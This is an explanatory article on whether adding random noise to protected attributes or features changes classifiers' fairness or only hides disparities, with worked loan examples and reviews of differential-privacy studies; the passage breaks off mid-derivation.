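# Noise and measured unfairness in classifiers: when noise reduces group disparities and when it hides them

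## How noise enters a classifier and how unfairness is measured

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, for example loan applications into "accept" and "refuse". Many banks and employers use classifiers that a computer program derived from past cases. To check whether the decisions are unfair to a group such as women or a racial minority, an auditor has to know which group each person belongs to. That information is sensitive, so organisations sometimes alter it at random before anyone uses it, which is called adding noise. Sometimes they add noise to the rest of the data as well. Noise usually shrinks the measured differences between groups, either because it changes the classifier's decisions or because it makes the measurement less accurate.

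### The parts of a classifier

Suppose a bank decides on loans using facts about each applicant, such as income, savings and postcode. These facts are the features, $X$. The label $Y$ is the correct answer for that applicant, which is 1 if they would repay and 0 if they would not. The bank has both features and labels for past customers, and a training program searches for a rule that reproduces the labels from the features. The bank then applies the rule to new applicants, whose labels nobody knows yet. The rule's output is the decision $\hat{Y}$, with $\hat{Y}=1$ for the favourable decision. People with $Y=1$ are "qualified", and the qualified share of a group is its base rate.

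The protected attribute $A$ is the characteristic, such as sex or race, by which the auditor compares groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, explain that a bank can still discriminate after deleting this column from its data, because other features, called proxies, often reveal it. For example, one can often infer race from a US zip code, as Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) note in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*. Proxies also limit the effect of noise, since randomising the race column leaves the zip code column intact.

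### Measures of unfairness

The simplest measure compares acceptance rates. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who get the favourable decision:

$$|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=2)|$$

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and accepts 600 from group 1 and 400 from group 2. The acceptance rates are 60% and 40%, and the gap is 20 percentage points. (Some papers call the same quantity statistical parity, statistical disparity or the mean difference score.)

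This formula does not depend on who would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other and still have a gap of zero, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. This can happen unintentionally if the bank has little training data on one group and so chooses badly within it. They also point out that when base rates differ, requiring a zero gap rules out even a classifier that never makes a mistake.

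Their alternative looks only at qualified people. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, the share of qualified people who get the favourable decision:

$$|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=2)|$$

Equalized odds is a stricter condition. It requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, a false positive being an unqualified person who gets the favourable decision anyway:

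$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=2) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

A perfect classifier always meets both standards, whatever the base rates.

The bank's acceptance rates of 60% and 40% can occur with very different results on these measures. If 600 people in group 1 and 400 in group 2 would repay, and the bank accepts exactly those people, the equal opportunity gap is zero and equalized odds holds. Suppose instead that 500 people in each group would repay. In group 1 the bank accepts 450 of them, plus 150 people who will default. In group 2 it accepts 350 of them, plus 50 who will default. The acceptance rates are still 60% and 40%, but the true positive rates are now 90% and 70%, and the false positive rates are 30% and 10%.

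An auditor needs at most three columns to compute any of these measures: the decision, the label and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they don't depend on the features or on how the classifier works. This lets an outsider compute them without seeing inside the bank's system, but the formulas also produce a result when the group column is full of errors. The true attribute is a person's actual group, and the true gap is the disparity computed with it. The measured gap is the disparity computed with whatever group column the auditor has.

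### Randomized response and local differential privacy

Deliberate errors in the group column usually come from randomized response, a technique that S. L. Warner proposed in 1965 for survey questions people might not answer honestly. In one version, respondents secretly flip a coin before answering whether they have evaded taxes. On tails they answer yes regardless, and on heads they tell the truth. A yes doesn't reveal whether a particular respondent evaded taxes, but the totals can be used to estimate how many people did. If 60% of respondents answer yes, about 50 percentage points come from those who flipped tails. The remaining 10 come from the half who told the truth, so about 20% of people have evaded taxes.

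Research on classifiers mostly uses symmetrical noise, in which a program keeps a person's true group with a known probability and otherwise records a different one. The resulting column is called the noisy attribute.

The size of that probability follows from a privacy guarantee. Differential privacy is a way of limiting, by means of random noise, how much anyone can learn about a single person from data or published results. According to NIST, the US standards institute, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed it successfully. In its central form, a trusted organisation collects the true data and adds noise to what it computes. Local differential privacy does without the trusted organisation: each person's data receives noise before anyone collects it. Formally, for any two true values $a$ and $a'$ and any recorded value $z$,

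$$\Pr(z \mid a) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr(z \mid a')$$

where epsilon ($\varepsilon$) is the privacy parameter. A smaller epsilon means more noise and stronger privacy, because the record then depends less on the truth.

With two groups, let $p$ be the probability of keeping the true value. A record of "group 1" then arises with probability $p$ from a member of group 1 and $1-p$ from a member of group 2. The guarantee caps the ratio $p/(1-p)$ at $e^{\varepsilon}$, and using the whole allowance gives

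$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

which is the form that Makhlouf and Arcolezi (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, use. At epsilon = 1 the program keeps the true group 73.1% of the time and flips it 26.9% of the time. If the bank did this to its 2,000 applicants, the people on record as group 1 would be, on average, 731 real members and 269 people from group 2. An auditor who compares mixed groups like these will find a smaller gap than the true one.

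With $k$ groups the probability of keeping the true value is $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+k-1)$, so the same epsilon produces many more errors when there are more groups to choose from:

| Epsilon | True value kept, two groups | True value kept, six groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 24.8% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 35.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 59.6% |
| 4.5 | 98.9% | 94.7% |

Not all noise in group columns is added deliberately. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) mentions survey respondents who conceal their group because they fear discrimination. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) adds crowdsourced labels, third-party records, and software that guesses the attribute. Such errors may be more common for some people than for others. In randomized response, by contrast, the chance of an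 error depends only on a person's true group, so among people in the same group the errors are unrelated to income or to the classifier's decision. Much of the mathematics relies on this. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a standard fairness correction still helps when the group column is moderately noisy, but show by counterexample that the guarantee can fail when the errors are related to the classifier's output.

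### Where the noise enters

Most research on randomized response examines noise in the group column of the training data. This noise can affect a classifier in two ways. First, the training program may treat the column as one more feature. Makhlouf and Arcolezi study this case by training one model on the original data and another on data with a randomized group column, then testing both on the same original test data. Second, a method for correcting unfairness may use the column. Awasthi and colleagues study a method from Hardt and colleagues that adjusts a trained classifier's decisions for each group until equalized odds holds. They use a noisy group attribute to work out the adjustments but the true attribute to apply them. Their example is hiring, where an employer may have only unreliable past records but can usually check the current applicant's attribute.

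Noise in an audit, by contrast, cannot alter decisions the classifier has already made. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes audits of this kind on LinkedIn's ranking systems. LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its US members. It applies randomized response to those records, with six categories and an epsilon of 4.5, which changes 5.26% of them. It then combines the result with estimates based on surname and location. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that an epsilon of 4.5 alone gives weak protection. The system relies mainly on encryption and on deleting individual records after each run.

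Some classifiers also use the protected attribute as an input when making decisions, though Lamy and colleagues note that the law commonly forbids this. Suppose the bank sets a different score threshold for each group to equalise true positive rates. If an applicant's recorded group is wrong, the bank applies the threshold meant for another group. Mozannar and colleagues construct a classifier that satisfies equalized odds when groups are defined by the noisy attribute but violates it when they are defined by the true one. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) presents a training framework that allows for noise in the protected attribute both in the training data and in future cases.

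Finally, the noise may be in the other features. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) considers people who distort their own data before sending it to a trained classifier because they do not trust its operator. An organisation can also add noise to the features it trains on. In both cases, the noise may obscure proxies for group membership, which randomising the group column leaves unchanged.

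### Why organisations add it

People who deliberately add noise to data usually do so to protect privacy. Makhlouf and Arcolezi note that Google has used local differential privacy to collect data from Chrome users, and that Apple has used it to gather statistics on the words and emoji that iPhone owners type. With demographic data, Osoba and colleagues worry that someone could re-identify individuals from supposedly aggregate results, or use a dataset built for fairness checks to discriminate.

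The law also restricts the collection of group data, while creating a need for it. Mozannar and colleagues write that US credit card companies may not ask applicants about their race but must prove that their decisions do not discriminate. They propose that individuals release their group through randomized response, but say they do not address whether the law would allow even this.

*Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, introduced by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work effectively, which gives them a reason to try altered data first. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the permission now extends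 to all AI systems, and legislators rejected a proposal to relax "strict necessity" to plain necessity.

In *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025) design noise for the group column to make the classifiers trained on it fairer, and treat privacy as a by-product. They contrast this with central differential privacy, which earlier studies found to worsen unfairness.

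### Did the decisions change, or only the measurement?

After the bank introduces noise, its next audit might show that the gap has fallen from 20 points to 10. A classifier trained on noisy data may now accept 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 2. Or the bank may accept the same 600 and 400 people as before, while the auditor compares groups that have been mixed together. The outcomes for applicants change only in the first case.

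To tell whether noise reduces a disparity or only hides it, one can compute the gap with the true attribute before and after adding the noise. Makhlouf and Arcolezi do this in their experiments by training on noisy data and testing on the original, as do Ghoukasian and Asoodeh. Makhlouf and Arcolezi argue that this is the right test in any case, because a model in real use will probably receive true data, and even if it doesn't, proxies may reveal a person's group. An auditor who has only the noisy attribute cannot run this check directly.

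The two effects can also interact. Awasthi and colleagues observe that random noise makes a classifier "appear more fair than it actually is", so a correction method that relies on the noisy column changes the classifier less than it should. The measurement error then affects decisions, such as who gets a loan. A report that noise has narrowed a gap is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether the decisions changed or only the measurement did.

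## The case that noise on the protected attribute makes a model fairer

Suppose a bank's loan records include a column for sex, and the men repaid more often than the women. A model trained on the records may learn to favour men. If someone adds random errors to the column before training, many of the people recorded as men will be women, and the repayment rates of the two recorded groups will move closer together. The column then predicts repayment less well, so the model relies on it less. When the bank applies this model to new applicants whose sex is recorded correctly, men and women who are otherwise alike should get more similar decisions. On this argument, the gap shrinks even when an auditor measures it using the applicants' true sex.

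### Training on noisy data and testing on true data

Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, tested this on three public datasets. Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $26,000, with gender as the protected attribute. ACSCoverage concerns public health insurance in Texas, with disability as the protected attribute. LSAC follows law students up to the bar exam, with race as the protected attribute. For each dataset, they randomised four sensitive columns of the training data, including the protected attribute, then trained a model built from decision trees and tested it on original records. They tried seven kinds of noise, including randomized response, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

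On Adult, the model trained on the original data gave women the favourable prediction 44% as often as men, and the demographic parity gap was 37 percentage points. Under the strongest noise, the ratio rose to about 48% and the true gap fell to about 34 points, still more than nine-tenths of its original size, while performance dropped by about 1%. The equal opportunity gap also shrank slightly. One measure got worse on ACSCoverage, where the accuracy gap between disabled and other people widened from 17 to 30 points.

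More noise would hardly have helped. Releasing a column gives up some privacy, so Arcolezi and colleagues divide a total epsilon among the four. Their preferred method gives each column a share proportional to its number of possible values. On Adult, these are 2 for gender, 5 for race, 41 for native country and 74 for age, so gender gets 2/122 of the total. Even at a total epsilon of 50, which they describe as almost no privacy, gender's share is only 0.82, and randomized response records about 31% of people under the wrong gender. This explains why the improvement on Adult persisted at every privacy level under this method but disappeared at high epsilon when they divided the total equally. At their lowest total, 0.25, all four columns are close to pure noise, so a gap of about 34 points is roughly the smallest that randomizing them can achieve with this model.

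In *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2023) compared adding noise to the protected attribute alone with adding it to several sensitive columns. On one dataset, randomising the protected attribute alone reduced the gap between groups from 23 points to 15, while randomising all the sensitive columns reduced it to zero. They attribute the difference to proxies among the other columns. The gap can also reach zero because the model cannot tell good applicants from bad ones, as happens with enough noise in their synthetic data, where the sensitive columns are the model's only inputs.

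### The majority-vote model

In a 2024 paper, Makhlouf, Arcolezi, Stefanović and Palamidessi give a mathematical explanation of why the gap falls. People with the same combination of features $x$, such as income, savings and postcode, share a profile, but they may belong to different groups, here group 1 and group 0. The theory assumes that the trained model predicts by majority vote. For each profile and group, it gives the favourable decision if at least half of the matching people in the training data had a positive label. Real models also generalise from one profile to another, but a model with plenty of data on each profile should behave roughly like this.

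The vote depends on a margin, $\Delta_a$. This is the share of the whole dataset that consists of people with profile $x$, in group $a$, with a positive label, minus the corresponding share with a negative label. The model accepts group $a$ if $\Delta_a \ge 0$. After randomized response, which keeps the true group with probability $p$, the margin for people recorded as group $a$ is

$$\Delta'_a = p\,\Delta_a + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\bar a}$$

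where $\bar a$ is the other group. The formula holds because the people recorded as group $a$ are a fraction $p$ of its real members and a fraction $1-p$ of the other group's members. The noise ignores features and labels, so both fractions keep their original balance of positive and negative labels.

For example, take 1,000 past borrowers with the same profile, 500 from each group, in two versions of the data:

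| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 300 repaid, 200 defaulted | 150 repaid, 350 defaulted | 450 repaid, 550 defaulted |
| Version B | 350 repaid, 150 defaulted | 200 repaid, 300 defaulted | 550 repaid, 450 defaulted |

In version A the margins are +0.10 for group 1 and −0.20 for group 0. A model trained on the true column accepts everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0, a gap of 100 points. At epsilon = 1, $p$ is 0.731 and group 1's margin becomes 0.731 × 0.10 − 0.269 × 0.20 = +0.019. This is still positive and group 0's margin is still negative, so no decision changes. At epsilon = 0.5, $p$ is 0.622 and group 1's margin becomes 0.622 × 0.10 − 0.378 × 0.20 = −0.013, so the model rejects everyone. Group 1's margin changes sign at epsilon = ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69.

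In version B, the margins are +0.20 and −0.10. The switch happens at the same epsilon, but group 0's margin turns positive, so the model accepts everyone.

The gap falls from 100 points to zero in both versions, and so does the equal opportunity gap, but the consequences for borrowers are very different. Among 1,000 new applicants just like these, 500 people in group 1 lose their loans in version A, including 300 who would have repaid, and nobody in group 0 gains anything. Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other is called levelling down. In version B, 500 people in group 0 gain loans, of whom 200 will repay and 300 will default. The model's accuracy drops from 65% to 55% in both versions.

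Under strong noise, then, the model gives everyone with a given profile the majority label among all the people who share it. Since the margins are measured in people, a larger group has more influence. In one of the paper's synthetic datasets, group 1 members with a certain profile make up 35% of the dataset and all have positive labels, while group 0 members with the same profile make up 15% and all have negative labels. The formula predicts that the model will accept both groups when epsilon is below ln(0.35/0.15) = 0.85. In the experiment, the gap did start to fall at 0.85.

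### From one profile to a whole population

Within a single profile, randomized response can leave the gap unchanged or remove it but cannot reverse it, because that would require the noise to make the recorded group wrong more often than right. Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove this first and then extend the result to the overall demographic parity gap.

The extension needs two more assumptions. The first is that discrimination is uniform, meaning that if group 0 is at a disadvantage for some profile, group 1 is not at a disadvantage for any other. The second is that the features are independent of the protected attribute, so each profile is equally common in both groups. Under these assumptions, the new gap lies between zero and the old one. This result holds whether the disadvantaged group is the minority or the majority, and it is the strongest theoretical support for the view that noise makes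 models fairer.

However, independence means that there are no proxies, and according to the paper, real data usually contains them. With proxies, the theorem is weaker. If the model favoured group 1 without noise, adding noise cannot increase the gap in group 1's favour, but it can make the model favour group 0 instead, possibly by a larger margin.

The paper's synthetic dataset S5 was built to show this, and the majority-vote rule is simple enough to apply to it by hand. Each group is half of the dataset, and the percentages below are shares of the whole.

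| Profile | Group 1 labels | Group 0 labels | Decision, true column | Decision, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% positive, 24% negative | 0% positive, 3% negative | Reject both | Reject both |
| 1 | 17% positive, 3% negative | 17% positive, 27% negative | Accept group 1 only | Accept both |
| 2 | 3% positive, 0% negative | 3% positive, 0% negative | Accept both | Accept both |

With the true column, the model accepts 46% of group 1 and 6% of group 0, a gap of 40 points. The margins for profile 1 are +0.14 and −0.10, so below epsilon = 0.34 the model accepts people with profile 1 in both groups. Because 88% of group 0 has profile 1, against 40% of group 1, group 0's acceptance rate rises to 94% while group 1's stays at 46%. The gap is then 48 points in favor of group 0. In the experiment, Makhlouf and Arcolezi measured a gap of 39 points before the reversal and 46 after. By the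 same hand calculation, accuracy falls from 77% to 67%.

Proxies can also make the noise useless. In another of the synthetic datasets, the model treats both groups identically within every profile, but the overall gap is 26 points because one group more often has the profile that the model accepts. Randomising the group column leaves this gap unchanged, even at epsilon = 0.1.

There is a similar theorem for the equal opportunity gap. Its proof relies on qualified people in the two groups having the same distribution of features. With this condition and uniform discrimination, the gap after adding noise lies between zero and the old gap. Real proxies would often violate the condition, since qualified applicants from different groups may well live in different postcodes. The theorem as stated instead assumes that people with the same features are equally likely to be qualified whichever group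 they belong to. Under majority voting, that would mean the two groups' margins always have the same sign, so the model would already treat the groups alike within each profile and noise would change no decision.

### Results on real data

Makhlouf and Arcolezi then tested the theory on four real datasets. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the records, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over 100 runs. They randomised only the protected attribute.

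COMPAS contains 5,915 defendants in Florida, each with a score for their risk of reoffending, and a low score is the favourable prediction. Noise reduced the gap between black and other defendants from 21 points to 15. On LSAC the gap between black and other law students fell from 13 points to 9, and on Adult the gap between women and men fell slightly. On German credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the results rose and fell without a clear trend. The researchers attribute this to a breach of the uniform discrimination assumption, because women had the better record among applicants with one kind of credit history and men had the better record among those with the other. Noise had only a minor effect on accuracy in all four datasets.

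The direction of the changes fits the majority-vote model well:

| Dataset | Share of positive labels | Whose acceptance rate moved |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 24% | Non-black defendants, down |
| LSAC | 94% | Black students, up |
| Adult | 82% | Women, up from 91% to 93% |
| German credit | 71% | Women, slightly up |

Where most labels were positive, the worse-off group gained. On COMPAS, where most labels were negative, the six-point improvement helped neither group of defendants, because fewer non-black defendants received a low-risk prediction and no more black defendants did than before.

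Makhlouf and colleagues had already varied the share of positive labels within a single dataset, which avoids the many other differences between the four datasets. They changed the income that counts as "high" in Adult, which changes the labels but not the people. Noise mainly raised women's rates when the cut-off was low and many people had positive labels, but mainly lowered men's when the cut-off was $50,000, which few people reach. They found the same pattern on COMPAS. They also found that noise can create a disparity where there was little before. With the lowest cut-off on Adult, adding noise widened a small gap in false positive rates.

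### Designing the noise to reduce the gap

Randomized response gives both groups the same probability of a truthful record. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh let this probability differ between groups, and look for the combination that minimises "data unfairness" at a given epsilon. Data unfairness is the difference between the recorded groups in the share of positive labels.

For two groups they derive an exact solution. The larger group's records become coin flips, correct 50% of the time. The smaller group's records are correct with probability

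$$1 - \frac{e^{-\varepsilon}}{2}$$

which is 81.6% at epsilon = 1 and approaches 100% as epsilon grows. The larger group stays at 50/50 however weak the privacy. (For more than two groups there is no such formula, and they find the best probabilities numerically, with a limit on the total share of wrong records.)

Suppose the bank has 800 men, 60% of whom repay, and 200 women, 40% of whom repay. At a very high epsilon, the new column lists about 400 men as men, and the other 400 men and all 200 women as women. The recorded men still repay 60% of the time, but the recorded women now repay 53.3% of the time, because two-thirds of them are men. Data unfairness has fallen from 20 percentage points to 6.7, though the true repayment rates of men and women have not changed.

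This makes comparisons at equal epsilon less informative than they look. At epsilon = 4.5, randomized response leaves 98.9% of records correct, while the new mechanism still makes half of the larger group's records incorrect. It would not be surprising if the noisier mechanism reduced the gap more.

The target is also questionable, because it depends on the noisy attribute. If coin flips replace everyone's recorded group, the two recorded groups have the same share of positive labels and data unfairness is zero. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh recognise that pure noise would score best, and exclude it by requiring the mechanism to use its full privacy budget. That requirement keeps some information in the column, but a lower score still shows only that the column is less informative about the labels.

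They also prove a theorem that is meant to connect data unfairness to the classifier's decisions. It concerns classifiers that accept as many people as have positive labels, and that no other such classifier beats on accuracy or on the demographic parity gap without doing worse on the other. For these, an earlier result by Kamiran and Calders implies that

$$\text{classifier's gap} = \text{data unfairness} - \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{c}, \qquad c = \frac{2 n_0 n_1}{(n_0+n_1)^2}$$

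where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the groups. A perfectly accurate classifier reproduces the gap in the labels, and each point of accuracy given up buys a fixed reduction. If two classifiers have equal accuracy and the group sizes are the same in both datasets, the last term is identical for both, so the one trained on data with less unfairness has the smaller gap.

Those conditions are hard to meet. Noise can change a model's accuracy, and it generally changes the recorded group sizes. In the example above, the share of people recorded as women rises from 20% to 60%, and $c$ changes with it. Ordinary training also isn't guaranteed to produce a classifier that is optimal in this sense.

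Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't show that anyone is treated differently. For example, a bank might accept exactly the applicants who would repay, 600 of 1,000 in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another. If randomized response at epsilon = 1 is applied to the group column, the recorded groups still have about 1,000 members each and the classifier is still perfectly accurate, so every condition is met. The noise multiplies the true gap by 0.46 (the attenuation factor), so the gap between recorded groups is 9.2 points instead of 20, but the bank accepts the same people as before. The theorem's "classifier's gap" is measured between recorded groups, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish a change in decisions from a change in measurement.

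Ghoukasian and Asoodeh tested on original data, so their experiments can show whether noise makes a model fairer. With gender as the protected attribute, their noise mechanism nearly halved both the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap on LSAC, and reduced them by at least 2% on Adult, with accuracy close to that of a model trained on true data. They also compared it, at epsilon = 1, with two methods designed to correct unfairness. FairProjection adjusts a trained model's predictions to meet a fairness target. FairBalance weights training examples so that positive and negative labels are balanced within each group. In each cell below, the established method comes first and the noise mechanism second. The mean equalized odds gap is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

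| Dataset and established method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Mean equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, FairProjection | 86.1%, 86.1% | 11.5, 11.0 | – | 6.7, 5.8 |
| COMPAS, FairProjection | 68.1%, 68.1% | 26.8, 24.3 | – | 22.3, 20.2 |
| Bank marketing, FairBalance | 84.5%, 90.1% | – | 8.6, 3.7 | 2.3, 2.7 |
| Student maths grades, FairBalance | 91.7%, 91.6% | – | 5.8, 5.1 | 5.2, 5.1 |
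| German credit, FairBalance | 70.4%, 76.3% | – | 19.7, 19.7 | 17.2, 20.6 |

The noise mechanism performs well for such a simple method. On COMPAS, its advantage over FairProjection is larger than the statistical uncertainty, but on Adult the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On bank marketing, it is more accurate than FairBalance and much better on equal opportunity. On German credit, it is more accurate than FairBalance, but its mean equalized odds gap is 3.4 points worse, with overlapping confidence intervals.

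The researchers compared FairProjection with the noise mechanism only at the accuracy that the noise mechanism happened to reach. At that accuracy, a gap of 24.3 points remained on COMPAS. FairProjection lets users accept lower accuracy in exchange for a smaller gap, so an organisation that wanted a gap of 5 points could set that as a target. Randomising the race column gives it no comparable control.

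### What noise adds beyond deleting the column

At epsilon = 0 with two groups, the recorded group is a coin flip and contains no information. Makhlouf and Arcolezi point out that this is equivalent to removing the protected attribute from the data. If noise makes a model fairer by making it rely less on that attribute, then deleting the attribute should be a simpler way to get the same effect.

In the majority-vote model, noise at any epsilon either leaves a profile's decisions as they were with the true column or gives both groups the decision of the profile's overall majority, which is exactly what a model without the column would do. Lowering epsilon switches more profiles to the no-column decision, starting with those where one group's margin is much larger than the other's.

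Moderate noise could still have an advantage. Suppose the full model favours group 1 and deleting the column would make it favour group 0, as in S5. If many profiles switch at different levels of epsilon, some intermediate level might bring the overall gap closer to zero than either extreme. But finding that level requires measuring the gap with the true attribute, and anyone with access to the true attribute could use a correction method directly.

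None of these studies reports a comparison between adding noise to the protected column and deleting it, though deletion is the obvious baseline. They compare noise with the original data, with other kinds of noise and with methods such as FairBalance. The improvements on COMPAS and LSAC show that a model trained on a noisy column is fairer by some measures than one trained on the true column, but not that it is fairer than one trained without the column. Only the comparison with deletion matters for lenders and employers whom the law already forbids to use sex or race in decisions. If their model never had the column as an input, randomising it changes nothing, unless they also use it to correct the model.

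Adding noise to the protected attribute also shares the main weakness of deleting it, because proxies remain. For this reason, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) calls leaving out the protected attribute ("fairness through unawareness") generally insufficient. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a stronger version called suppression, which also removes the features most closely correlated with the group. Randomising several columns at once, as Makhlouf and colleagues do, is a gradual form of suppression.

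Adding noise to the protected attribute preserves information about groups as a whole, while deleting the attribute destroys it. The randomized response that Osoba and colleagues use in LinkedIn's audits still lets them estimate disparities, which they could not do with an empty column. Training methods that use group labels to reduce unfairness can also still use a noisy column, but the noise is a drawback because these methods rely on accurate information about who belongs to which group.

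*FairSplit* (2026) measures that loss for one such method, on a dataset of celebrity photographs. Ordinary training produced a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points. With 10% of the group labels flipped, equivalent to randomized response at an epsilon of about 2.2, the method still reduced the gap to 28.3. With 30% flipped, an epsilon of about 0.85, the benefit was gone. Deleting 30% of the labels instead did much less damage, leaving a gap of 28.0.

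## The case that noise in the features makes a model fairer

Randomising the group column leaves proxies such as postcode intact, but adding noise to the features themselves makes people from different groups look more alike in the records. If the bank decides on the noisy records alone, the noise changes who gets a loan, so an auditor who knows people's true groups should see a smaller gap too.

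### How far features can separate two groups

The total variation distance measures how different the groups' features are. Take any set of feature values, such as all northern postcodes, and compare the share of each group that falls in it. The distance is the largest difference that any set can produce:

$$d_{TV}(P_1, P_2) = \sup_S \, |P_1(S) - P_2(S)|$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the distributions of the features in the two groups. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

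A classifier that uses only the features accepts everyone whose features fall in some set $S$. Its demographic parity gap is the difference between $P_1(S)$ and $P_2(S)$ for that one set, so it can't exceed the largest difference over all sets:

$$\text{demographic parity gap} \le d_{TV}(P_1, P_2)$$

*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) gives an early guarantee that limits the gap between groups for every classifier built on a given version of the data. An organisation that blurs its data before sharing it can therefore limit the gap in classifiers that other people later build using only that data.

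Suppose 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 live in northern postcodes, and the bank sees only whether a postcode is northern or southern. The distance between the groups is then 40 points. If a program replaces a random half of the entries with coin flips between north and south, the recorded shares become 60% and 40%, and no rule based on the new column can produce a gap between the groups above 20 points.

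The distance also determines how well anyone can guess a person's group from the features. With two groups of equal size, the best possible guesser is right with probability $(1+d_{TV})/2$, which is 70% before the noise and 60% after it. Researchers often train a second model, called an attacker, to guess the group, and treat its failure as a sign that the features no longer reveal the group.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that removing all group information makes some errors unavoidable when base rates differ. If a classifier's demographic parity gap is zero, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference in base rates. With base rates of 60% and 40%, that could mean an error rate of 10% in each group, or 20% in one and zero in the other.

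### An example with normally distributed scores

Suppose the bank uses only one feature, a credit score. Scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in both groups, but the mean is 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. The bank accepts everyone who scores above 0.5. Now suppose it adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 3 to every applicant's score before deciding. This raises the variance of the scores within each group to 4.

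| | Group 1 accepted | Group 2 accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 30.9% | 69.1% | 38 points |
| Noisy scores | 40.1% | 59.9% | 20 points |

These are true gaps, as large as the bound allows, because no rule separates the groups better than a threshold halfway between their means. Group 1 gains about nine points and group 2 loses about nine. The decisions now depend partly on luck. An applicant with a score of 1.5, whom the bank would certainly have accepted before, now has a 72% chance of acceptance. The bank also makes more mistakes about who will repay.

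The bound limits the largest possible gap, but the gap under a particular rule can still grow. Without noise, a bank that accepts only scores above 3 accepts 0.1% of group 1 and 2.3% of group 2, a gap of about 2 points. With the same noise as before and the same threshold, it accepts 6.7% and 15.9%, a gap of about 9 points. Noise spreads the scores out, so many more people exceed a high threshold, and more of them come from group 2, whose scores were closer to it. If the bank instead raised the threshold to keep its total number of loans constant, the gap would fall to about 1.4 points. So whether noise narrows the gap can depend on whether the bank adjusts its threshold.

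### Noise in training and noise at the time of decision

The bound applies only if the classifier receives noisy features when it makes decisions. If the bank adds noise to its training data but scores new applicants on clean data, the gap is bounded by the distance between the clean distributions instead. In the credit score example, because the noise is symmetrical, training on noisy scores might well produce the same threshold of 0.5, and the gap would then stay at 38 points.

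Noise in training can still affect decisions by changing which features the model relies on. Makhlouf and colleagues use this to explain why randomising several columns narrowed the gap more than randomising the protected attribute alone. In their synthetic data, the gap disappeared at an epsilon of 2 when three columns were randomised, but only at 0.1 when just the protected attribute was. However, part of the difference comes from the amount of noise. The three columns have 12 possible combinations of values, so at an epsilon of 2 the mechanism leaves a person's record intact only 40% of the time, while randomising the protected attribute alone leaves that attribute correct 88% of the time.

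Noise at the time of decision comes with a firmer guarantee. Suppose each applicant's features pass through a mechanism that satisfies local differential privacy, with one epsilon for all the features together. The chance of acceptance can then differ between any two applicants by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, and so can the chance of refusal. The same holds for group averages, and together the two limits give

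$$\text{demographic parity gap} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

At an epsilon of 1, the maximum gap in acceptance rates between the groups is 46 points, reached when the bank accepts 73.1% of one group and 26.9% of the other. The maximum is 24 points at an epsilon of 0.5 and 98 points at 4.5, which barely restricts the gap. The same formula also caps the difference in acceptance rates between people who would repay and people who would default, so noise strong enough to guarantee a small gap between groups also guarantees that the bank is bad at choosing borrowers.

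Xie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy for Fairness*, try to improve this trade-off by choosing what the noise leaves visible. In their method, a trained encoder first converts the features $X$ into an intermediate form, and a differentially private mechanism then randomises it to give the released version $Z$. They measure what $Z$ reveals with mutual information, $I$, which is zero when two quantities are unrelated. For a protected attribute $A$, they show that

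$$I(A;Z) = I(X;Z) - I(X;Z \mid A) \le \varepsilon - I(X;Z \mid A)$$

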